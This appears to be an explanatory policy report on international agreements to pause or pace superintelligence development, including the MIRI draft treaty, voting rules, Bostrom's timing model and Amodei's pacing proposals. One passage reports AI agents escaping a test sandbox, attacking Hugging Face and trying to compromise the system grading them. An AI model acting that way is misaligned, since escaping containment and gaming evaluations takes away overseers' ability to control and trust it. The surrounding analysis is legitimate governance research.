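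A powerful state might refuse to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the NPT to continue its nuclear programme and that sanctions did not stop it. They suggest stronger measures that negotiators could add, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, or a requirement to place important data centres in third countries. Without such measures, the clause would be much easier to enforce against a small state than against either of the two governments that run the agreement.

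The draft treaty sets no conditions for relaxing its restrictions, but the accompanying paper suggests some. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over several years, and there would have to be an established consensus that their methods work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on the misuse and spread of AI, and a cautious global project under international monitoring. World leaders might add requirements on unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt could reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they designed the agreement to last for decades if necessary.

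After MIRI published the draft, researchers argued online about whether it needed a more definite exit plan. Critics of the draft prefer a plan in which governments let AI development continue slowly, up to the most capable systems that people can still control, and use those systems for safety research. They object that the MIRI draft restricts the research that could eventually justify lifting the ban. One critic reported that international restrictions of this kind often collapsed in simulation exercises, and argued that researchers should therefore make progress quickly while the restrictions last.

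A defender of the draft treaty replied that it already creates a body that can change the rules. This body could judge the evidence once someone could show convincingly that a system was safe, and it would know far more than anyone writing a plan today. The critic answered that if the body started approving AI development, it would produce the slower development that the critics had wanted.

The defender is right that the draft has institutions that could lift the ban, but they could act only if researchers produced the necessary evidence. Researchers cannot build a long record of successful alignment work if the rules prevent them from running the experiments. The draft permits supervised training up to 10²⁴ operations with approved methods. That may be enough for some of this work, depending on how well results from small models apply to much larger ones, which the two sides dispute. The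 critics' case is strongest if the restrictions are likely to fail within a few years. If they could last thirty years, there would be much more time to work out the conditions for lifting them.

### Scientific consensus as a test

The Statement on Superintelligence and the MIRI paper both make scientific consensus a condition for going ahead, but neither specifies whose agreement would count. Most of the people who know frontier AI best also build it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff between them, while roughly 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Many of the 5,000 would gain financially if the ban ended. A panel would need their practical knowledge but would have an obvious conflict of interest if they dominated it.

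Opinion in the wider field is divided. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform humans at every task would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. If that share fell to 10% during a ban, one government could call this a broad consensus that AI was safe, while another could point to thousands of experts who still feared a catastrophe. A treaty would need to define the group and set a figure before anyone knew which side the figure would favour.

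The experts' answer also depends on what they are asked. Finke considers asking a council of experts to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, such as human extinction, over the next 25 years with and without the treaty. As printed, the test would end the treaty if the treaty made a catastrophe substantially *less* likely, but Finke presumably means the opposite. Even with that corrected, the experts would have to predict how companies and governments would behave after the treaty ended, and knowledge of machine learning doesn't qualify them to do that. A government might also care more about mass unemployment than the council did, or accept a higher risk.

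Finke suggests a list of technical problems similar to the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Experts could probably agree on whether somebody had solved a particular problem, but they might still disagree about whether the list was complete, which matters more for safety.

Finke expects companies to try hard to meet any condition for relaxing the restrictions, whatever its original purpose, and expects others to try to keep the restrictions even after AI becomes safe. Under a consensus test, both groups would have reason to fund sympathetic research and lobby over who sits on the panel. The restrictions would also affect the panel's membership, since only researchers permitted to work on the relevant methods would have recent experience with them. The parties could reduce these problems by excluding anyone with a large financial interest, publishing minority opinions and choosing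 the members before anyone proposes lifting the ban. As a first step, Finke recommends surveying American and Chinese experts on the main risks and the most promising ways to address them. Their answers would probably conflict at first, but they might reveal some unexpected agreement.

A strict consensus test could also delay safe AI for too long. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity, supports restraint in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) but weighs its benefits against the harm of waiting. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% annual risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. If safe superintelligence could remove both dangers, another year's delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight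 one gives to people alive today and to future generations.

By that standard, waiting a year would be justified if it reduced the risk from 5% to 3%, but not if it reduced the risk from 0.30% to 0.25%, even if experts still disagreed about the remaining danger. Carlsmith thinks the first few years of a slowdown would easily be worthwhile. The calculation is a useful check on demands for near certainty, but it would not work as a treaty condition, because the parties have no reliable way to measure how much the risk falls each year.

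### Why approving progress is harder than stopping it

Carlsmith distinguishes between "red-lighting", halting further development, and "green-lighting", approving the next step once it is safe enough. A complete regime would do both repeatedly. Developers would have to meet a safety standard at each new level of capability, so a single successful pause would not end the restrictions.

This arrangement is fairly easy to imagine within one country. A company would give a regulator its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a planned system is safe. The regulator would not build AI itself and would keep the company's methods secret from competitors. Similarly, the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft but does not manufacture them.

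The United States and China would find it much harder to agree on a regulator they both trusted. Suppose an American company applied to an international body for permission to train a stronger model. The body's experts might need to study the company's algorithms to judge whether the model would be safe. If some of those experts were Chinese, or might secretly work for China, the US government would expect the algorithms to reach China. If China also had a secret AI project, the information could speed it up. Carlsmith therefore worries that each approval could shorten how long the other restrictions stay effective.

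Inspectors need less information to enforce a halt than to approve a new system. For a halt, they have to establish that a group of chips is not carrying out a large training run, which they may be able to do without learning how to build a better model. Before approving a system, they have to understand why it is safe, and that explanation may depend on the developer's most valuable secrets.

The MIRI draft requires the technical body to give the American and Chinese governments all the information it receives, unfiltered. This may be tolerable while developers can use only methods on an approved list, since there is less to steal. But researchers who asked to use a new method would have to disclose it to the body, which would then pass it to their country's main rival.

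Governments could avoid the problem by sharing all their methods openly, but the leading country would lose its advantage and the methods would be more likely to leak to illegal projects. Alternatively, one country or alliance could control all approvals and exclude its rivals. That would protect its secrets, but it would also give it dangerous power over everyone else. Carlsmith also suggests more neutral evaluators, or AI tools that help check a safety case, but does not claim that either would be enough.

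Safety research may be easier to share than the full design of a frontier model. A treaty could require developers to publish the safety methods they relied on, so that experts in both countries could test them on models the limits already allowed. The international body would then need confidential access only to confirm that a developer had used those methods correctly. This would put fewer secrets at risk, but developers would still want to hide any safety method that also made models more capable.

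The parties might not be able to put off these decisions for long. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could probably prevent the most dangerous AI development for at least a few years by controlling computing power, but doubts it could do so for decades while training methods kept improving. If he is right, the first serious application to build a more capable system could come while the United States and China were still learning to trust each other's inspectors.

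## The risk of a ban that is too hard or too easy to relax

Governments that ban superintelligence could later err by keeping the ban after the reasons for it have gone, or by lifting it while those reasons still hold. Most safeguards against one mistake make the other more likely, because a procedure that stops reckless decisions to lift the ban will also stop some sound ones. How demanding the procedure should be depends partly on which mistake would do more harm.

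### Which mistake would be worse

The main argument for fearing an early end to a ban is that extinction is irreversible. Governments that keep a ban too long can still lift it later, but if they lift it too early, there may be nobody left to correct the mistake. This is partly why Scher and colleagues planned for a long halt, which world leaders could still end early. They consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

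This argument works only if governments would lift a ban that was no longer needed. Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped bring the dangers of AI to wide attention, doubts that they would. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he warns that a pause could become a "permaban", and compares the problem to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. A government that had planned to lift the ban in 2040 might prefer 2045 when the time came, and then delay again.

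Delay could become endless even if every official reasoned consistently. People who are neither old nor ill have the most to gain from waiting for safer AI, and if such people are always in charge, each new group may choose to wait. Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless delay in most circumstances, but less so where an international body has broad discretion over timing. A worldwide ban would create that situation, because no competitor would be free to go ahead.

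If a safe superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, delaying it would also mean more deaths, as in Carlsmith's calculation. Bostrom puts the present toll at 170,000 deaths a day. Governments could lift the ban later, but that would not help anyone who had died in the meantime.

### How long Bostrom would wait

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence would lower everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

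(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. That figure is less alarming than it looks because the comparison's only alternative is giving up superintelligence forever.

He then allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Let p be the chance of catastrophe today, r the rate at which research lowers it, m₀ the present yearly death rate (1/40) and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The wait that maximises life expectancy is

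t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is zero or less, the best choice is to launch at once. The table applies this formula to two starting risks.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait from a 20% risk | Best wait from a 50% risk | Risk remaining at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 20% or 50% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
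| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

In Bostrom's simpler model, a long wait makes sense only if research reduces the risk at a moderate rate. Waiting is pointless if research achieves almost nothing, and a short wait is enough if research moves fast. Even at a moderate rate, such as a tenth of the risk each year, people would launch superintelligence while the risk of extinction was still 19%. Another year's research would then lower the risk by about two percentage points, slightly less than the average person's chance of dying during that year. More elaborate versions of the model, which allow for impatience, risk aversion and a better quality of life after the launch, change the waiting times but seldom make them very long.

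The calculation counts only people alive today, and Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations to later work. One way to include them is to focus on humanity's survival and replace the individual death rate with the 0.1% yearly risk of a non-AI catastrophe that Carlsmith assumes. If superintelligence would remove nearly all of that risk, and the AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the same formula gives a wait of 29 years instead of eight months. The AI risk remaining at launch would be 0.9%.

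Most of the disagreement about delay is therefore about how much weight future people should get. Some risk may be worth taking even for their sake. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. Not everyone alive today wants the gamble that Bostrom's figures support. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, writes at 58 that AI might kill him before he reaches 65, and calls the case for acceleration abhorrent.

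Bostrom also disagrees with MIRI about when to stop. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system with general human-level abilities, when they can study that system before releasing it widely. He would therefore move quickly to that point and then pause for some months or a few years. Scher and colleagues would stop earlier, before anyone trains a dangerous model. Their ban would forbid the most useful experiments if Bostrom is right about safety research, but his pause might start too late if they are right about the dangers.

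In another version of the calculation, Bostrom assumes that nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is and developers learn more from repeated tests. A system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes each test 80% of the time, so one pass is weak evidence that it is safe. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, without fixing a date in advance. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. Under a treaty, whether they do so depends on the voting rules.

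### What each veto adds

Suppose a council votes on a proposal to relax the ban. Each member backs a justified relaxation with probability 0.8 and an unjustified one with probability 0.3, and decides independently of the others. If each of n members has a veto, a justified relaxation passes with probability 0.8ⁿ and an unjustified one with probability 0.3ⁿ. These probabilities are only illustrative, but they show how quickly adding vetoes lowers the chance that any relaxation passes, including a justified one.

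| Voting rule | Justified relaxation passes | Unjustified relaxation passes |
|---|---|---|
| One decision-maker | 80% | 30% |
| Two members, each with a veto | 64% | 9% |
| Five members, each with a veto | 33% | 0.2% |
| Ten members, each with a veto | 11% | 0.0006% |
| Ten members, eight votes needed | 68% | 0.2% |
| Ten members, six votes needed | 97% | 5% |

Giving each of ten members a veto would almost eliminate unjustified relaxations but would block nearly nine out of ten justified ones. A ten-member council that required eight votes would do better on both counts than two members with vetoes. Individual misjudgements tend to cancel out when there are more voters, as long as no single member can decide the result.

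That advantage depends on the members making their mistakes independently, which they probably would not. They would read the same studies, hear from the same companies and watch one another's votes. If two members always voted alike, the second veto would add nothing, and an unjustified relaxation would pass 30% of the time. If they disagreed as often as the assumed probabilities allow, no unjustified relaxation would pass, and a justified one would pass 60% of the time. The United States and China might vote alike when both wanted the economic benefits of stronger AI, which is when a second veto would be most needed. They might split over a relaxation that favoured one of them, even if it was safe. They could also trade votes, making a decision about AI safety depend on tariffs or Taiwan.

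The table also covers only a single vote, but supporters of a failed proposal can try again. If the two-member council voted afresh every year, a justified relaxation would have a 95% chance of passing within three years, but an unjustified one would have a 61% chance of passing within ten. A refusal causes delay, whereas nobody can take back a permission that has already produced a superintelligence. This favours a stricter rule than the single-vote figures do, at least for the largest relaxations.

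A veto blocks tightening too, as it does under the consensus rule in the MIRI draft. If each of two members had a veto, 36% of justified cuts in the compute threshold would fail. Drafters could instead let either member lower the threshold and require both to raise it. Then 96% of justified cuts would pass, but so would 51% of unjustified ones, and the member that made an unjustified cut could refuse to reverse it. The restrictions might get steadily stricter for no good reason. To prevent this, a cut made by one member could lapse after a year unless the other agreed to keep it.

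### What research on flexible treaties predicts

Political scientists have studied how governments commit to agreements when they don't know how those agreements will turn out. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that a limited duration can make a treaty more reliable, because governments are more willing to accept terms they can renegotiate later.

The 1962 International Coffee Agreement gave each exporting country a quota to raise and stabilise prices. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries expected their production to grow. They could all accept the quotas because the agreement had a fixed term. Governments changed the quotas in new agreements in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and by 1983 Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2% to 30.8%. Although each agreement ended, the cooperation lasted for decades.

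Koremenos also examined a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, dating from 1925 to 2004. About 60% involved high uncertainty, meaning that later events could greatly change who gained, or that nobody knew how the agreement would work. Governments were more likely to set a fixed term in those cases. *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, an earlier article by Koremenos, found that fixed terms are also more common when governments are more averse to risk, and less common when they are more burdensome to use.

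An AI treaty would involve about as much uncertainty as a treaty can, so this research points to a fixed term followed by renegotiation, much as Finke proposes. But a lapse would be riskier than it was under the coffee agreements, when exporters who failed to renew might see prices collapse but could negotiate again the next year. If an AI treaty lapsed, a member might build a superintelligence before the next meeting. The research therefore supports scheduled renegotiation more strongly than automatic expiry.

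Governments also need new evidence between negotiations. Haftel and Thompson (2018), in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, argue that governments renegotiate when they gain new information about a treaty's legal and political consequences. Coffee exporters had new figures after every harvest, but a ban on large training runs would stop much of the activity that could show whether the ban was still necessary. Koremenos's *Loosening the Ties that Bind* describes a related problem called noise, which is variation in outcomes that the agreement did not cause. Noise makes renegotiation less attractive because it obscures what the agreement has achieved. Ten years without an AI catastrophe might mean that the ban had worked, or that the danger had never been as great as people feared. To get better evidence, the parties would have to run supervised experiments.

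Trade agreements often have another kind of flexibility, an escape clause, which lets a government break a rule temporarily when political pressure at home becomes too strong. In *The optimal design of international trade institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner modelled such clauses mathematically and found that they make agreements easier to reach and longer-lasting if a government that uses one faces a penalty agreed in advance. Governments use the clause all the time if the penalty is too low, but if it is too high, they can't use the clause when they need to and may abandon the agreement instead.

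An escape clause could suit some parts of an AI treaty. For example, it might let a government postpone an inspection or keep an undeclared chip cluster running for six months in exchange for extra monitoring afterwards. An escape clause would not suit the ban itself, because a country that built a superintelligence during a temporary exemption could not undo that when the exemption ended. If the country kept control of the system, it could probably also ignore any penalty.

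### The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission was supposed to review its ban on commercial whaling by 1990, and the ban is still in force. The commission's members are governments that have joined a 1946 convention, and changing its catch limits takes three quarters of the votes cast. In July 1982 they voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. Whalers had hunted several species close to extinction, and scientists could not reliably estimate how many whales of other species were left.

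The decision required the commission to assess its effects on whale stocks by 1990 and to "consider modification" of the zero limits. By 1990 the commission's scientists had assessed some of the stocks, but the limits stayed at zero. The scientists then developed a cautious method for calculating how many whales people could safely catch. When the commission declined to adopt the method in 1993, the chairman of its scientific committee resigned in protest. The commission accepted the method a year later but would not use it until members agreed on an inspection system, and negotiations over that system eventually collapsed.

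By then many governments opposed whaling for reasons that had little to do with the number of whales. They thought it was cruel or wrong, so better population estimates could not change their minds. Whether they kept the moratorium too long depends on which reasons count. The scientific case for a complete ban had become weak for some minke whale populations, but it remained strong for Antarctic blue whales, which were still very rare.

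The voting rule favoured whichever limit was already in force. Supporters of the moratorium needed three quarters of the votes to adopt it, but only slightly more than a quarter to keep it. In 2018 Japan proposed a return to limited commercial whaling, which needed 51 votes to pass. It received 27, with 41 against. If the moratorium had been set to expire in 1990 unless members renewed it, its supporters would have needed three quarters of the votes to keep it.

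Japan left the convention on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. Norway was never bound by the zero limits because it objected in time, and it had been hunting commercially since 1993. A ban that is too hard to relax can therefore end too early for the countries that most want to break it, because they leave or opt out.

An AI treaty could easily repeat parts of this history. It would start with a strict limit and a promise of scientific review. Some governments might later want to keep the limit because of unemployment or for religious reasons, even if researchers had solved alignment. Japan's departure did not endanger the other members, and most whale populations could survive a few countries hunting them, but a single country that left an AI treaty to build superintelligence could defeat the treaty's purpose. Scientific review would also be harder,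 because scientists can count whales during a moratorium but can't observe a superintelligence that nobody has built.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's promise to pause is an example of a restriction that was too easy to relax. In September 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set the safeguards required at each level of AI capability and promised to pause the training of more powerful models if those safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge and relied on published safety roadmaps and risk reports instead. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

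Anthropic dropped the pledge after less than two and a half years, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The reason was not that researchers had found a way to make powerful AI safe. The argument is serious, since a company that stops alone may achieve little, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic already had competitors. The company had therefore made a promise that it could keep only while the sacrifice was small enough.

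Anthropic could rewrite its own policy, but a government would need the consent of other members to change a treaty. A treaty would also bind competitors, which would remove much of the reason for giving up the commitment. That reason could return if a country outside the treaty began to catch up, or if one member suspected another of cheating. A government in that position would probably use its right to withdraw, and the other members could not vote to stop it.

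Opponents of a ban already make this argument about countries. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) claims that if the West banned superintelligence, China would gain a monopoly on it, and that North Korea or criminal groups might develop it in secret. The point about China is a strong objection to a ban that only Western countries adopt, but a much weaker one to a treaty that China has joined and that inspectors can verify. Anthropic's reversal is therefore better evidence against relying on voluntary promises than against a treaty.

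### Who controls permission to resume

Whoever decides when development may resume could gain enormous power. Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) raised this concern before the treaty drafts, warning that safety rules could leave the most powerful AI to organisations rich enough to build it or unscrupulous enough to steal it, and that these groups could become stronger than any state. Howard preferred openly shared models, which would spread power more widely but make a ban impossible to enforce.

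Carlsmith points out that rival powers have no neutral regulator to approve new systems. Under an international ban, the governments that grant permission might therefore also be the ones that benefit from it. Bostrom says that enforcing a pause would take a powerful system of control, which might push the world toward totalitarianism.

One reply from MIRI and its allies, in If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, is that governments can already ban dangerous technologies, and banning one more would add little to their power. The ban would apply to governments too, so no state could build the superintelligence it denied to companies. Enforcement would not intrude much on ordinary people, because cutting-edge AI still requires huge numbers of specialised chips.

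The second reply is that continuing without a ban would be worse. Scher and colleagues expect that a private company would otherwise build superintelligence with little public oversight, and that perhaps one to ten people would control it. They accept that governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers, and suggest reducing that risk through narrow legal powers, openness and control by several countries.

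These replies are convincing about the period when the ban is in force. A government barred from building superintelligence can't use it to dominate others, and inspecting data centres is a modest power by comparison. But the claim that enforcement would not be intrusive depends on the research restrictions working. If Anyone Builds It accepts on the same page that people might be able to do significant AI development on a laptop in ten years if research and chip design continued, and MIRI's agreement could last much longer than that.

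The replies are less convincing about the end of the ban. Only Council members vote under the MIRI draft, so the United States and China could let themselves build a superintelligence and keep the ban for everyone else. The treaty's other members could then be worse off than if there had been no treaty, because they would have given up any chance of competing.

Carlsmith suggests spreading oversight among several independent bodies, requiring transparency, and giving the institutions an expiry date so that they can't entrench themselves. The expiry date should end the officials' powers but not the ban. Drafters could also require any permission to build superintelligence to include binding terms on who would control the system and how other countries would share in the benefits. They could give countries outside the Council a vote on those terms. This would add vetoes or votes at the point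 where the whaling commission deadlocked, but only for the decision that nobody could reverse. Smaller changes, such as a modest increase in the compute threshold, could follow a quicker procedure.

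## What a temporary slowdown would give policymakers and researchers

Governments would need working safety methods, tests they trust and inspectors they can agree on before they could write a good ban on superintelligence, let alone sensibly lift one. They have very little of this so far. Supporters of a temporary slowdown think people could produce much more of it while AI capabilities grew more slowly.

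### What people could do with the time

Five kinds of work might benefit from a delay, but some of them need more than time.

| Work | What it needs besides time | Does it need more capable AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Frontier models, chips and skilled researchers | Partly, and experts dispute how much |
| Better tests | Access to models during and after training | Partly, to check whether the tests predict how stronger models behave |
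| Working verification | Chips, data centres and engineers | No |
| Drafted and corrected rules | Expert staff and some experience of the rules in use | Mostly not |
| Negotiation | Governments that want an agreement | No |

Diplomats can settle voting rules, definitions and inspection rights without waiting for a new model. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy group AI Safety Connect, wants a slowdown mainly for such work. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, he lists verification against secret development, independent assessment of dangerous abilities, and shared incident monitoring with crisis procedures. Nine of the twelve leading AI companies have each set their own thresholds for when a model needs extra caution. They could agree on a common standard using the models they already have.

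Engineers can also develop verification equipment on today's chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that secure monitoring devices inside chips would take two to five years to develop. A one-year slowdown would cover only part of that time, so governments would have to rely on inspectors and cameras at first.

Lawmakers can draft a rule in advance but may have to see it in use before they can correct it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law, SB 53, and kept another as its real policy. A regulator would notice this kind of evasion only after companies started filing their documents.

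Tests and safety research depend more on the models themselves. Researchers can study how today's models cheat or deceive people, but somebody eventually has to train a stronger model to find out whether a test predicts its behaviour. That training could continue under a slowdown but not under a complete pause, though a pause would give researchers longer to study each existing model before a new one replaced it.

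Outside experts often lack access to models that companies have already built, and the most capable system may exist only inside the company that trained it. More time would not help a regulator who cannot examine that system. People outside the companies would therefore need a right of access to make much use of a slowdown.

### How far AI advances while lawmakers work

Laws take a long time to pass and take effect. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Most of the draft SAFE AI Act, for example, would take effect 18 months after Congress passed it. If Congress needed another six months to pass it, most of the rules would start to apply two years after lawmakers had settled what they should cover.

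One way to measure how much AI changes in that time is the "time horizon" used by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. If the horizon doubles every d months, then over a delay of T months it grows by a factor of

2^(T/d)

Over a 24-month delay, the horizon grows 64-fold if it doubles every four months and 8-fold if it doubles every eight. Suppose lawmakers write a rule for a model that can do one hour of a person's work, and the rule requires someone to check each finished task. At the faster rate, the model available when the rule takes effect can do 64 hours of work, or eight working days, before anyone has to check it.

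| Time for the horizon to double | Growth over 24 months | Growth if a pause takes up 12 of them |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | About 300-fold | 17-fold |
| 4 months | 64-fold | 8-fold |
| 196 days | 13-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 8 months | 8-fold | 2.8-fold |

The figures of 89 days (since 2024) and 196 days (since 2019) come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) puts the doubling time at 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Four months is therefore a reasonable assumption for recent progress, while eight is longer than any of these estimates.

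These measurements have serious limits. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, lowering recent models' results by up to 20%, so 89 days is probably somewhat too short. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had reached at least 16 hours by that spring, so these tasks cannot show how fast the horizon has grown since then. Most of the tasks involve software. A model that fails half the time is not ready to work alone, and a horizon 64 times as long does not make a model 64 times as dangerous.

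The last column of the table shows why a pause could help lawmakers. If the horizon doubles every four months, stopping progress for one year out of two would cut its growth from 64-fold to 8-fold. Halving the speed of progress throughout the two years would have the same effect. Both calculations assume that companies actually limit the horizon's growth, but developers can sometimes lengthen it by improving the software around an existing model.

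### The Pacing the Frontier letter

More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They believed that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

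The letter's signatories asked for the means to slow AI later, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) instead reported that they urged the government to slow AI immediately so that safety measures could catch up. Because the signatories were asking only for the means to slow AI, people with very different views could sign. Danny Sawyer, a signatory at Google, thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he thought a plan would be better than a panicked reaction to a crisis.

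The letter signed by OpenAI, Google and Meta staff is good evidence that many people inside the companies want to be able to slow AI development, but weak evidence that they want to slow it now. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms* reports that Dawn Song, who works on AI research at Meta, argued that nobody can reliably build the tools for a slowdown during a crisis. Governments could accept that argument without slowing anything yet, because they can develop verification equipment and draft agreements without a slowdown, though they would have less time to finish them.

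### Amodei's case for an extra year or two

By September, Amodei (2026) wanted the slowdown itself, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives two reasons for the change of mind. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Amodei thinks this has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026.

The other is an incident that July, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes how hundreds of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to compromise the system grading them. The agents did little lasting damage. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over much of the world's internet-connected equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

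In 2023, thousands of people signed a letter calling for a six-month pause, but Amodei thinks a pause then would have made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to learn about alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Researchers can learn from today's models both how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Amodei believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities and they spent that time on alignment.

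The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the work Amodei has in mind. Developers would run their operations more carefully, improve alignment, test models for longer, and study interpretability, the science of what happens inside a model. Amodei admits that researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of that. All of this work can begin on existing models, without first building a much more powerful system. But the essay doesn't estimate how much a year of it would reduce the risk.

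The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
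3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI promised to match it. Banks already have government supervisors working inside them, so the arrangement is not new. It would also give outsiders some of the access they lack. The companies have admitted evaluators, thezvi reports, but have not shown them everything an employee would see, to protect their trade secrets. Evaluators may also lack independence. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A firm with that much to lose might hesitate to criticise its client.

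The second step may be illegal under US antitrust law. Holland & Knight warns that American courts could treat an agreement between competitors to slow development as a restriction of output or innovation under the Sherman Act. Existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection. Companies might therefore need Congress to pass a new law before they could slow down together, which would delay the slowdown for the same reason that AI rules are delayed. The American Conservative argues that regulation would also protect Anthropic and other established companies from smaller competitors. That is a reason to examine who benefits from each rule, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

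For the third step, Amodei proposes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the SALT agreements that capped American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that satellites could count missiles, but nobody can measure self-improvement from outside a data centre. Evaluators inside a company might be able to measure it. For that to work, China and the United States would have to give people they both trusted access to their most secret projects.

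The same article criticises Amodei for relying on chip controls to hold China back. It describes a mathematical model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a race between two countries. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the follower races to catch up. The follower stops racing if it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but not if it has fewer chips. If that is right, Washington could make good use of a slowdown by sharing evidence from accidents with Beijing. Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data.

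In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks developers can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. As thezvi notes, he doesn't explain how the company would recognise that point, or whether he would support a pause if every relevant country joined.

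### A test of whether waiting pays

A simple calculation can separate the disagreements about delay. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe if development continues at its present speed, and L the loss if it happens. Let q be the share of that risk that waiting would avert, and c the cost of waiting, including the benefits of AI that people would receive later. Waiting pays if

q × p × L > c

Suppose the probability of catastrophe, p, is 0.1, the loss it would cause, L, is 100, and the loss from waiting, c, is 2 in the same units. If waiting averts 30% of the risk, its expected benefit is 0.3 × 0.1 × 100 = 3, which is more than c. If it averts only 10%, the expected benefit is 1, and the world should not wait. Waiting breaks even when q, the share of the risk it averts, is c/(p × L), or 20%.

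| Chance of catastrophe (p) | Share of the risk that waiting must avert (q) |
|---|---|
| 2% | 100% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 20% | 10% |

People who disagree about delay often have similar values of p. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, and they quote Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate, reported in The Korea Times, is 10–20% over thirty years. Given these costs, anyone who accepts a figure in that range should favour waiting if it averts more than a fifth of the risk, and perhaps even if it averts much less.

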